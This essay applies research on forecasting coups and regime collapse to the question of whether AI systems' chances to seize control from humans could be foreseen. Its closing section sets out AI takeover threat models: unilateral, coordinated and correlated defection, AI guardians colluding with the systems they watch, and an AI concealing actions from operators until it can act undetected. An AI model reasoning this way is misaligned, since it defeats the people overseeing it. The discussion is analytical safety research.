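By 2003 neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, yet specialists agreed that the Syrian government was in far more danger of one. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) uses this example to explain why counting recent coups does not measure the danger of another. Syria's rulers had kept the army in check with patronage, by filling it with men from loyal ethnic groups, and by having rival forces watch one another. If they had stopped, plots would probably have followed. A country may have no coups because hardly anyone could carry one out, or because its rulers work hard to prevent them.

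Belkin and Schofer define coup risk by the lasting conditions that make a coup possible, not by triggers. They compare it to heart disease, in which high cholesterol raises the risk of a heart attack over many years, while a stressful event may trigger one immediately. On their account, a trigger cannot produce a coup without those lasting conditions. The line between the two is not always clear, and they admit that a civil war, for example, can be both.

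Their index of risk has three parts. The first is the strength of civil society, meaning the independent organisations that could resist a coup. This is hard to measure directly, so they count memberships in international non-governmental organisations. The second is the government's legitimacy, which they measure by how openly and regularly political groups compete. The third is whether the country has had a successful coup in the past ten years. They calculated the index for 167 states between 1960 and 2000, treating each country in each year as a separate case, and divided the cases into quarters.

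| Risk score | Country-years | Coups and attempts | Country-years with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,366 | 7 | 99.6% |
| Second quarter | 1,365 | 46 | 96.9% |
| Third quarter | 1,363 | 76 | 95.0% |
| Highest quarter | 1,369 | 198 | 87.3% |

The most dangerous quarter contained about 60 per cent of all coups and attempts. A country in that quarter had one roughly every seven years, compared with one every 195 years in the safest quarter. But even among the most dangerous cases, nearly nine years in ten passed without an attempt.

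The warnings look better over a longer period. Of the 103 countries that spent at least one year in the highest quarter, 70 had a coup or an attempt at some point in the four decades. This is partly circular, because a successful coup raises a country's score for the next ten years, which helps put it in the highest quarter. The index also benefited from hindsight, because Belkin and Schofer chose components that earlier research had linked to coups and then tested the index on much the same period. Their result therefore shows that the components are associated with coups, but not that anyone could have forecast coups in 1960.

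Triggers are much harder to study in this way. Nobody has figures on officers' grievances for every country. Protests are easier to count, but the data sometimes give only the year, so researchers cannot always tell whether a protest came before a coup or in response to it.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

A model can be very good at ranking countries by risk and still be wrong about most of the countries it flags, because coups are rare. Suppose that five of the world's 160 larger countries will have a coup attempt next year. A model flags the 25 countries it considers most dangerous, and four of the five are among them. The share of its warnings that come true is

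share = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here h is the proportion of countries with a coup attempt that the model flags (4 of 5, or 0.8), f is the proportion of the other countries that it flags by mistake (21 of 155, or about 0.135), and b is the proportion of all countries that have a coup attempt (5 of 160, or about 0.031). The result is 0.16, the proportion of flagged countries that have a coup attempt. A flagged country is more than twenty times as likely to have one as a country the model did not flag, but 21 of the 25 flagged countries have none. To catch the same four coup attempts and be right half the time, the model can flag only four of the 155 other countries by mistake.

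Predicting whether an attempt will succeed, or when it will happen, is harder still. If half of all attempts succeed, the expected number of successful seizures of power among the model's 25 flagged countries is only two. The chance of an attempt in a flagged country in any given week is about 0.3 per cent.

Real forecasts resemble this invented one. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017) covered 161 countries, and its highest risk was 12 per cent, for Burundi. Ward and Beger point out that ten countries with a risk of 10 per cent should produce one attempt on average. If the risks are independent, there is still about a one in three chance that none of the ten has an attempt. So a year without an attempt in Burundi would not show that the forecast was wrong, and neither would an attempt in a country with a risk of 2 per cent.

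Forecasts can be tested fairly only in large numbers. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten of the countries rated at 10 per cent will go on to have an attempt. Forecasters usually test the ranking with the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The invented model scores about 0.83, and Belkin and Schofer's four quarters alone give about 0.74. Because the AUC does not depend on how rare coups are, a model can score well and still give many false alarms.

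Ward and Beger also checked what their models would have shown before earlier coups, using only the data available at the time. For 2016, the year of the failed coup in Turkey, the models ranked the country 26th for overall risk of an attempt, up sharply from the year before. A diplomat in Ankara might have found that rise useful, but a government watching the countries in most danger would have had 25 others to consider first.

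Their indicators are also remote from the events they predict. The models rank the United States 103rd, with a risk of about 2 per cent, which Ward and Beger say looks high because American infant mortality is higher than in other rich countries. Infant mortality does not cause coups, but it tends to be high in countries with conditions that do. Ward and Beger add that they cannot measure what goes on inside the White House or the Kremlin, or say which events should count as warnings. A model of this kind could have placed Germany among the countries in danger in January 1933, but it would not have included Papen's visits to Hindenburg.

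### The coups of 2020–23

Between 2020 and September 2023 there were 15 coups and coup attempts, all but one of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) used this period to test a machine-learning model in *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They trained it on data from 1970 to 2019, then used it to estimate each country's risk for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The model combined lasting weaknesses, such as poverty, inequality, bad government and a very young population, with pressures that change from year to year, such as slow growth, inflation and political unrest. It also used each country's recent history of coups.

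Ten countries had coups in this period, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model rated at highest risk. The AUC was 0.878, which is high for a forecast of rare political events, but 16 of the 25 had no coup in more than three and a half years. Cebotari and colleagues did not publish the predictions for high-risk countries that had escaped a coup, because of the "understandable sensitivities", so readers cannot judge whether the false alarms were narrow escapes or mistakes.

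The ranking of the 25 probably overstates the model's accuracy a little. It averages each country's predicted risk over three years, and a recent coup raises the predicted risk. A country that had its coup in 2020 may therefore rank higher partly because of that coup. This does not affect the prediction for the year of the first coup, and it seems unlikely to account for all nine. Cebotari and colleagues say that the model picked up differences between countries better than changes over time.

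Niger's predicted risk rose from about the 72nd percentile of the sample in 2020 to the 99th by 2022, partly because its neighbours Mali, Burkina Faso and Chad had just had coups. The presidential guard overthrew the president in July 2023, when he was reportedly about to dismiss its commander. Cebotari and colleagues had chosen not to predict such triggers, which they call "quite random and unpredictable". Anyone following the model would have expected trouble in Niger, but would have had no reason to expect it that month or from that officer.

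Models can also rank countries correctly but get the total number of coups wrong. Ward and Beger expected about five attempts in 2017 but thought this was probably too many, since much of their data came from decades when coups were more common. Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d’État*, found a larger shift. He estimates the risk of a successful coup mainly from a country's median age, and finds it highest where half the people are younger than about 20. But the risk dropped abruptly for young and old countries alike once the Cold War ended, so he built separate models for the years before and after and left out 1990–94. If fitted in 1989, his model would have predicted too many coups for years. Cincotta considers such models too uncertain for forecasts about single countries, but says they have identified, five to twenty years ahead,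 groups of neighbouring countries where political changes would occur.

It is also easier to check a model against past coups than to publish forecasts and wait, and few people have published forecasts for long. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder published yearly coup forecasts for 2012 to 2015. CoupCast, which Curtis Bell created at One Earth Future, used machine learning to make regular forecasts. Its old estimates stop in August 2021, a month before soldiers overthrew the president of Guinea. The project then moved to the University of Central Florida. Jonathan Powell, who helped compile the list of coups described above, now runs it from the University of Kentucky, and according to its website it was due to relaunch in spring 2025.

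### Rulers who misjudged their own position

Most of these models describe a country's circumstances and leave out its rulers' decisions. Treisman (2020) studied those decisions in *Democracy by mistake* to find out why autocrats, who have the motive and the means to keep power, so often lose it to democracy. According to some theories, they give up power deliberately, for instance to prevent a revolution or to persuade citizens to fight in a war.

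Treisman collected every democratization between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions because scholars disagree about what counts. He dropped 46 of the 316 episodes because he could find no real reform behind them. He summarized the events of each of the remaining 270, drawing on more than 2,000 sources in all, and sorted the episodes into three groups. In the first, the ruler chose democracy. In the second, he lost power without making any clear mistakes. In the third, he made at least one mistake that helped bring about democracy.

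Treisman defined a mistake as choosing a course of action when another feasible one had better prospects, given the real probabilities at the time. A ruler can therefore make a mistake by reasoning perfectly from false information, but losing a sensible gamble is not a mistake. He listed ten types, including offering too many concessions or too few, calling an election the ruler could have avoided, and losing a war he need not have fought. He graded his confidence in each judgement from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and counted only mistakes he judged at least probable.

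Mistakes contributed to 74 per cent of democratizations on average, or 67 to 85 per cent depending on the definition. Rulers chose democracy deliberately in about 23 per cent of cases, and lost power without a clear mistake in 3 per cent. General Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 believing that Britain would almost certainly not fight, and the defeat ended his regime. General Pinochet of Chile was certain he would win the 1988 plebiscite, but he lost it. In 19 to 30 per cent of cases, the ruler had avoidably alienated the army or the security services.

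A research assistant recoded 14 randomly chosen cases without seeing Treisman's results, and both of them found mistakes in 12. About two-thirds of the rulers who made mistakes made at least two, so a critic could reject one mistake in many of these cases without changing the classification.

Treisman and his assistant both knew that every one of these rulers had failed to keep the old order in place. If Fischhoff is right, this knowledge will have made the rulers' decisions look worse than they did at the time. Treisman has some protection against this bias, since he could sometimes cite warnings from before the event. For instance, the writer Alexis de Tocqueville warned of rising anger in France and proposed concessions before the revolution of 1848 overthrew King Louis-Philippe. Some rulers also admitted their errors, but they too were speaking with hindsight. The agreement between the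 two coders doesn't rule out the bias, because both would have had it.

Treisman also studied only episodes that ended in democracy, and he makes no general claim about causes. Autocrats who stay in power must blunder too, and unless we know how often, we cannot say how much a blunder raises their risk of losing power. His cases, in which autocrats lost power, differ in important ways from the seizures of power in Rome, Russia and Germany. The Senate and the Provisional Government were not dictatorships, and no democracy followed their fall. Pompey, Kerensky and Papen each misjudged their position badly, but we remember them partly because of those mistakes. Treisman suggests that mistakes also help to destroy democracies, but leaves others to test this.

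Treisman regards mistakes as triggers. An autocrat's mistake leads to democracy where conditions such as economic development permit one, and merely replaces him with another autocrat where they permit only autocracy, so the finding does not make democratization an accident either. Every day, an autocrat has to judge the right amount of repression, keep his officers content and read a public that is afraid to tell him the truth. Treisman thinks the real puzzle is how some autocrats last so long. An observer might reasonably predict that such a ruler will make a serious mistake within ten years, even with no idea what it will be.

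### Whether one person's death changes what follows

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, tested on a large sample whether individual leaders matter. Assassins are more active in troubled countries, so comparing countries whose leaders were assassinated with all the rest would be misleading. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader survives is largely luck. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, and a bomb exploded behind the speaker's platform thirteen minutes later.

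Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They compared what happened after the successes and the failures, controlling for the weapon used because guns and bombs differ in how often they kill. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt on one. The deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect, perhaps because democratic institutions limit what any one leader can do and provide a successor.

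This is better evidence that individuals matter than any single case, because chance decided which leaders lived. It is also a net figure. Some deaths may have hastened democracy and others prevented it, so luck could have changed the outcome in more than 13 cases in a hundred. The comparison is between deaths and narrow escapes, so if an autocrat who survives a bomb responds by arresting his opponents, part of the difference comes from the effects of the failed attempt.

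The result helps a little with the three famous cases. Caesar was an autocrat killed by assassins, and one-man rule followed anyway, but an average effect of 13 points allows for many such exceptions. Jones and Olken studied leaders already in office, so their figures are of little use for Lenin, who in September 1917 was in hiding and governed nothing. When a ruler dies, others are waiting to take the office. If the patrol that stopped Lenin on his way out of hiding had recognised him, the Bolsheviks would have lost their leader while they were still arguing about whether to act.

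## Why foreseen openings tend to be closed and unforeseen ones used

Lasting conditions can make a seizure of power very likely even when who carries it out, and when, is a matter of accident. How conditions and accident combine depends on how many openings the conditions produce and on what people do about the openings they foresee.

### Many openings or one

Suppose that the same conditions produce n openings, that each has a chance p of success, and that the result of one has no effect on the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

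chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 and n is 20, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 88 per cent. If a plotter's illness removes one of the twenty openings, the chance drops only to 86 per cent. By Ben-Menahem's standard the fall of this government is close to necessary, even though a historian who studied only the successful attempt would find that it depended on a detail.

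Now suppose that only one opening will ever come, with an 88 per cent chance of success. This government is just as likely to fall, but the plotter's illness would cut the chance from 88 per cent to zero. Two governments in equal danger can therefore differ greatly in how much depends on one accident. The number of openings also affects how plotters behave. Those who expect more can wait for a good one, while those who expect no more may reasonably act on poor odds, because otherwise they will never get to try.

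A run of openings also makes it easier to foresee the period in which a government will fall than the exact date. If one opening arises each year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of bringing the government down, a forecaster who says it will fall within twenty years will be right about seven times in eight. But the chance, seen from the start, that it falls in a particular year is 10 per cent for the first year and drops to 1.4 per cent by the twentieth.

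Real openings are seldom independent. Suppose nobody outside the army knows whether it is loyal, and the chances are even. No attempt can succeed if it is loyal, but each has a 0.2 chance of succeeding if it is disaffected. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts falls to 49 per cent, because a loyal army defeats all twenty. Anyone who applied the simple formula would badly overestimate the danger.

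A failed attempt may also change the odds of the next one. If the arrests after each failure halve the next plotters' chance, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on, the chance that any of them ever succeeds stays below 19 per cent, however many attempts there are. But later attempts become more likely to succeed when others learn the method from an earlier one. If later generals, Caesar among them, learned from Sulla's march that soldiers would follow a commander against the city, then removing that one opening would have removed much of the later danger too.

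### What both sides can see

The formula has a fixed p, but governments guard against dangers they notice. Political scientists have a theory of this kind of anticipation for wars between states, and much of it also applies to seizures of power.

War destroys lives and property, so two states that knew how a war would end could both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. Baliga and Sjostrom conclude that the balance of power and the distribution of resources cannot explain war by themselves. A theory of war also has to explain why the two sides failed to make a deal.

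Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that wars are hard to predict because rational governments take whatever both of them can see into account when they bargain. If everyone knows that one army has doubled in size, its government demands more and the other concedes more, so the larger army changes the terms without causing a war. Bargaining can fail only because of something that at least one side cannot see. Gartzke compared this to the stock market, where traders have already acted on what they know, so only news moves the price. He thought researchers could do well at identifying states that will not fight, because they have no quarrel or no means, but not at predicting which of the states that might fight will do so.

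Gartzke's example is a dispute over $100 between two states, A and B. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war costs A $20, so fighting is worth $30 to A on average. A war costs B some amount c, which A does not know. A demands d dollars. B gets 100 − d by accepting and 50 − c on average by fighting, so it fights if d is more than 50 + c. A larger demand brings A more money if B accepts, but makes war more likely. Gartzke calculated that if A makes its best demand, B is as likely to fight as to give in. If he was right, the best forecast of which crises become wars would be little better than a coin toss.

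The calculation contained a mistake. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, pointed out that A must also count its own losses when B fights, and that this makes A more cautious. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, the chance of war is (d − 50)/C, and A's average return is

(d − 50)/C × 30 + (1 − (d − 50)/C) × d

For any C above $20, the average return is highest when d is 40 + C/2, and the chance of war is then 1/2 − 10/C. With C at $50, A should demand $65, which gives a 30 per cent chance of war and an average return of $54.50. Gartzke's original answer was $75, which gives a 50 per cent chance of war and an average return of $52.50.

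The correction doesn't refute the general idea, but it makes the idea much harder to test. The proportion of such crises that lead to war depends on what war would cost A and on the range and likelihood of B's possible costs, and nobody can measure either well. If the proportion were simply half, researchers could look for it in a large sample.

It also suggests that Gartzke put his point too strongly. Both sides know what war would cost A, yet that cost affects how often war breaks out. In the example, the chance of war is 30 per cent when war costs A $20, and would be 50 per cent if it cost A nothing. So visible facts can help an observer judge how dangerous a crisis is, though they do not show whether this particular B will fight.

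B could in principle tell A how much a war would hurt B, but Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the article Gartzke was building on, explains why that rarely works. B does best by claiming that war would do it little harm, whatever the truth, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

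### Guarding against the openings people notice

Plotters inside a state have even more reason to keep quiet. A general who tells the president that three regiments will follow him might win concessions, but he also reveals which regiments to disarm. Governments therefore usually guard against plotters instead of bargaining with them as they would with other states. They replace commanders, move units away from the capital and set rival forces to watch each other. Like bargaining between states, these measures remove most of the danger from an opening that the government has noticed.

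Take the twenty openings again, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The government foresees fifteen of them and guards against them well enough to cut the chance to 0.005 each. It misses the other five, which keep their original chance. With unequal chances, the total comes from multiplying the chances of failure:

1 − (0.995^15 × 0.9^5) = 0.45

Guarding has roughly halved the risk, from 88 to 45 per cent. The fifteen guarded openings now produce 0.075 expected successes (15 × 0.005), and the five unforeseen ones produce 0.5 (5 × 0.1). So about 87 per cent of expected successes come through openings the government did not foresee, although these were a quarter of the openings and no more dangerous than the others before guarding.

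Across many such countries, governments would foresee three-quarters of the openings. But a historian who studied only successful seizures would find that nearly all of them had surprised the government, and might wrongly conclude that nobody can foresee openings. The record of successes leaves out most of the good predictions because governments acted on them and prevented the seizures.

On the same figures, the government would gain more by finding an opening it had missed than by guarding the known ones better. Making the fifteen guarded openings perfectly safe would cut the total risk from 45 to 41 per cent. Finding one of the five missed openings, and guarding it just as well as the fifteen, would cut it to 39 per cent.

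This argument assumes that precautions work. If they only halved the chance of success at the fifteen foreseen openings, those openings would still account for 60 per cent of expected successes. A government may also see the danger but lack the means to meet it, as Kerensky's did in October 1917, when few troops would defend him. And the people able to take precautions may not want to, which was much of the trouble with the conservatives around Hindenburg.

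### When foresight brings on the attempt

Foresight can also cause the crisis. If both sides can see that power is about to shift from one to the other, the side about to lose has a reason to strike while it is still strong. Fearon described this as one way in which fully informed, rational states could still go to war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, then showed that the same reasoning covers many kinds of conflict, and he names mounting a coup as one of them. (He is not the Jonathan Powell who compiled the list of coups.)

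Suppose a president and a general share a country's revenue each year. If they fought today, the general would have a 70 percent chance of winning. But the president is training his own guard, and from next year the general's chance would be only 40 percent. A fight would permanently destroy a fifth of the revenue, and both men care about later years nearly as much as about this one.

If the general fights now, he can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the present revenue each year. If he waits, the president will be able to get 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, by fighting, and will not accept less. That leaves at most 52 per cent for the general, so he fights now.

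The president would gladly make concessions to avoid this, since he can expect only 24 per cent a year if the general attacks. He might promise the general 60 per cent for ever and keep 40, which both men would prefer to a fight. But once his guard is ready, he could get 48 per cent by fighting, and would have no reason to be content with 40. The general can work this out too, so the promise fails even if the president means it when he makes it.

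To solve the problem, the president would need something that could force him to keep his word later. Being more honest or explaining himself better would not help, since neither man is hiding anything. Courts enforce promises in ordinary disputes, but whoever wins a struggle for control of the state also controls the courts. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about states, where both sides know that a guarantee from the rising one will be worthless once it is dominant. The president could pay everything in advance, as Gartzke suggests states might do in principle, but few governments could hand over decades of revenue at once.

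Caesar faced the general's choice in 49 BC, and the commander who overthrew the president of Niger in 2023 may have faced it too.

Powell states the general condition as

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

Here M1(t) is what the rising side could secure by fighting at time t, M2(t) is what the declining side could secure, B is the value of everything they are dividing, now and in future, and δ is how much each cares about the next period compared with this one. The left side is how fast the rising side is gaining, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. When the left side is larger, the rising side can't credibly promise enough to keep the declining side from fighting. In the example, where fighting destroys a fifth of the revenue, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If the general's chance of winning had fallen only from 70 to 50 per cent, the president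 could have left him 60 per cent, and he would have waited.

The advantage of surprise can also make a peaceful bargain impossible. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff neither can trust the other, and a reputation for keeping his word is of no use to a gunslinger once he has been killed. Suppose the general would win 70 per cent of the time if he struck first and 20 per cent if the president did, and fighting would cost each of them a fifth of the revenue. The general will hold back only if peace gives him at least 50 per cent of the revenue (70 − 20), but the president will hold back only if it gives the general at most 40 per cent (20 + 20), so no division satisfies both. Fearon thought this extreme case was rare between states, since the powers that went to war in 1914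 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. It may describe conspiracies better, because a plot discovered a day early usually fails.

Gartzke doubted that this kind of explanation covers many wars. If a shift in power starts a war, he asked, how does fighting end it? Any settlement that eventually ends the war must somehow solve the problem of trust, and fully informed states could have agreed to it without fighting. Without such a settlement, they would have to fight until one could not go on, which would be so destructive that they would usually avoid war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, agree that the theory is incomplete unless it explains how fighting solves the problem, and they model a war as a series of battles to explain this.

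The objection is weaker when applied to seizures of power. A successful coup ends the problem of trust between two rivals because one of them is imprisoned, exiled or killed, often within a day. The winner does not have to trust the deposed president's promises, since the president no longer commands anyone.

Powell also points to a weakness in explaining every war by hidden information. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after it had become more certain about him. That knowledge had made war more likely, because Britain had learned that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted.

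### Shifts that someone chose, and shifts that nobody can stop

Seeing a shift in power coming sometimes prevents a crisis and sometimes provokes one. Debs and Monteiro (2014) help explain why in *Known Unknowns*, arguing that most large, rapid shifts between states come from a decision to build up military strength rather than from economic growth. If rivals can see the build-up perfectly, their threat to attack before it is complete deters the government from starting. If the build-up might go unnoticed, a government may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as settled. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone.

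In the example, the president could stop training his guard if he saw that it was provoking the general. But he cannot stop a shift caused by his own old age, a fixed election date or the legal end of a general's term, even though everyone can see it coming. He or others may be able to soften it, for instance by extending the general's term. So foreseeing a shift protects a government best when the side gaining power could choose not to gain it.

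Limited precautions may help even when a large shift in power is coming. In the *Hedging for Better Bets* model, a declining state that modestly contains its rival gives a hostile rival less to gain from pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of friendly intentions, and the declining state need not attack. On this account, preventive war is rational only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals conflict. This is less reassuring in a struggle for control of a government, where the goals usually do conflict, often openly.

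These theories are hard to check against the historical record. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected power to change, and that the actual change is a poor substitute. A general who struck because he wrongly thought his dismissal was near would support the theories, but he would look like a counterexample in data on actual changes in power.

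The worked case changes if precautions can provoke an early strike. Suppose that at two of the fifteen foreseen openings, the government's attempt to replace a commander leads him to act at once, with a 30 per cent chance of success.

| Twenty openings | Chance of at least one success | Share of expected successes through the five unforeseen openings |
|---|---|---|
| No openings guarded | 88% | 25% |
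| Fifteen guarded, to a chance of 0.005 each | 45% | 87% |
| Thirteen guarded to 0.005, two provoked to 0.3 | 73% | 43% |

Two provocations undo most of what guarding achieved, and most expected successes now come through openings the government had foreseen. Because the figures are invented, they cannot show which of the last two rows is closer to real politics. They do show that how often successes come as surprises depends on how often governments can guard themselves without cornering someone.

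### Opinions that people hide

Plotters hide their intentions. In a repressive country, much of the population may also hide its opinions, so a government can be close to falling without anyone organising against it. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this idea.

Kuran's argument uses an idea that Granovetter (1978) developed to explain riots. A person's threshold is the proportion of a group he would have to see join a riot before joining it himself. An instigator's threshold is zero, while a cautious person's may be close to 100 percent. Kuran applied this to people who dislike their government but keep quiet because speaking out is dangerous. The danger to each person falls as more people speak out.

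Suppose ten people in a town all detest the governor. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth. When the first goes out, all the rest follow. But if the second person were slightly more timid and waited for two others, the first would protest alone until the police took him away. A visitor who asked people's opinions would hear the same praise of the governor in either case. Even the second person may not know how many others she would wait for.

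Kuran (1989) used the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 as his main example. Neither the CIA nor the KGB expected it, and it surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile. Afterwards it seemed inevitable, because the revolution had exposed all the conflicts people had been hiding. In *Now out of Never*, on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran argued that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Their silence made governments they despised look invincible. Kuran told Persuasion that Lenin, only weeks before the February revolution, told an audience he would not live to see the great revolution.

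The theory implies that better intelligence gathering would help only a little, since agents who ask people what they think will hear the same lies as everyone else. Kuran stated this conclusion in the title of his 1995 article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. Repression worsens the problem by silencing more critics, which helps explain why autocrats make so many of the mistakes that Treisman counted.

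Hidden discontent is also easy to invoke after the fact. Any government that falls can be said to have been secretly hated, and people questioned after a revolution have reason to exaggerate how long they had opposed the old regime. A good theory must also explain why most unpopular governments survive. Even an observer who learned that most people in a country hated its government should expect it to last the year. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) used simulations to test Kuran's model against this problem, looking for the conditions that make sudden collapses more or less likely when they are possible but rare.

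Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, adds a role for organised revolutionaries. In his model, a small group uses violence to persuade the public that hostility to the government is more widespread than people had thought. The model has two stable outcomes. In one, a revolution may happen, and lasting conditions affect how many people are likely to join. In the other, a revolution cannot happen. So an observer who knew all the lasting conditions would still have to know which expectations people held to tell whether a revolution was possible.

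### When the period or the date can be foreseen

An observer can foresee the period in which a government is likely to fall if the conditions that endanger it are visible and keep producing openings, and the government cannot remove them. The observer can forecast only a broad outcome, such as the end of the Republic or some kind of military rule. The forecast also requires a reasonable estimate of how closely the openings depend on one another, since a single hidden fact, such as the army's loyalty, can make twenty chances succeed or fail together.

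People can foresee the date of an attempt when a known event, such as an election, a dismissal or the end of a command, will end somebody's advantage and nobody can guarantee that person's safety afterwards. The event sets the latest sensible moment to act, but a plotter who expects the government to be ready by then has a reason to move earlier. Knowing the date is little help in predicting who will win, as Pompey found in 49 BC.

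Neither the period nor the date is foreseeable when the danger is mainly what people are hiding, whether a secret plot, a concealed build-up of forces or a population's real opinion of its rulers. The same is true of a single opening created by accident, such as a ruler's sudden death with no agreed successor.

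## The argument that an AI's decisive chance could be foreseen

Some writers on AI think people could foresee any period when AI systems had a chance to take control from humans, as they can sometimes foresee when a government will be in danger. They argue that such a chance could come only from long growth in AI's power, which people would notice.

### What would count as a decisive chance

An AI system defects when it acts against the humans it should be serving. Most defections would achieve little, because people could switch the system off and repair the damage. A decisive defection opportunity is a situation in which defection by one or more AI systems would succeed and nobody could reverse it. Such an opportunity may exist without any system taking it.

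In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts these chances by how many AI agents would have to act and whether they would have to cooperate. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.) He treats each chance as a kind of decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an actor could take control of the world if it tried.

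| Kind of advantage | How AI agents would take control | What might keep it from arising |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acts alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to act together | Relying less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and denying them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Little that people could rely on, since cutting off communication would not be enough |
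| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Noticing and stopping each attempt before the next one begins |

Measures that stop one AI from seizing power alone may make it possible for several AIs to seize it together. To stop a very capable AI hacker, people may need an equally capable AI defending their networks, and they may need another to check work that no human can follow. These guardians would hold much of the power, and people would have to trust them not to join forces with the systems they were guarding against. Carlsmith thinks this is hard to avoid but not certain to happen. People could do some of the guarding with tools that have no goals of their own, or prevent the agents from planning together in private.

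Agents could also act at the same time without planning to. A war or a natural disaster might make a grab for power more promising for many of them at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to join it, much as officers join a coup when it seems to be winning. If the attempts came six months apart, people might deal with the first before the second began, but they would be much less likely to do so if the gap were a few days.

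Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superhuman AI. They divide AI development at a single point. Before it, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. They compare tests made before that point to letting a colleague play dictator of a small town, while neighbours watch and can still throw him out, to find out how he would behave as the real dictator of a country.

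Their worry would remain even if everyone knew the exact day on which AI would become able to take control, because nobody could safely test beforehand how it would behave afterwards. The argument for foreseeability concerns AI systems' chance to take control, not whether they would use it. Carlsmith adds that people will not necessarily know when they have reached the first such chance, and that more may follow.

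### The argument in four premises

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a version of the argument. He expects many AI systems with different goals to compete with one another, and doubts that any one of them, or any united group, will come to dominate. Wealth among people, power among countries and revenue among companies are all unequal, but one member rarely holds more than about 80 per cent of the total. AI systems might still learn to act as one, but Barnett expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, so power would also concentrate gradually. People could then predict the process, notice the harm before it became extreme, and pull back if it was too great.

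The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems could get a decisive defection opportunity only through a large shift in power towards them.
2. The shift will be gradual.
3. People will measure it as it happens.
4. The measures will track the real chance that defection would succeed.

If all four are true, people can foresee the period in which such an opportunity might arise. Barnett also expects that people could pull back, but this is a further claim. Governments have understood the danger of climate change for decades without agreeing to stop it.

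### Whether the chance requires a large shift in power

The first premise is hard to doubt for a single AI system acting alone. A system that depended on people for electricity, new chips and repairs might break into many computers and still be unable to keep control of a country.

But power can shift without any improvement in AI. A government could give an existing system control of weapons or power stations within weeks. A war could weaken the people who would otherwise resist. An AI system's chance of seizing power depends on its abilities, what people have let it control, and how well they could fight back.

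If "power" covers all three, the premise is close to true by definition, because a system that could not win last year and can win this year must have gained power relative to its opponents. But this definition makes the third and fourth premises harder to defend, because people would have to measure all three, and the best-known measurements cover only abilities.

### Whether the shift will be gradual

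The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the standard case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky answered almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano expects the world to have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI, so the first systems able to take over will appear in a world that AI has already transformed. More precisely, he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate, which would be hard to miss.

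Yudkowsky replied that one can always find something that changed smoothly before a sudden event. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Chimpanzees have most of the brain that humans have, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

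His most relevant example is an AI system that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95 per cent of what it does from them. It will do nothing, because they would catch it. A slightly better system, certain that it can hide everything, will act. A small improvement in ability therefore completely changes behaviour.

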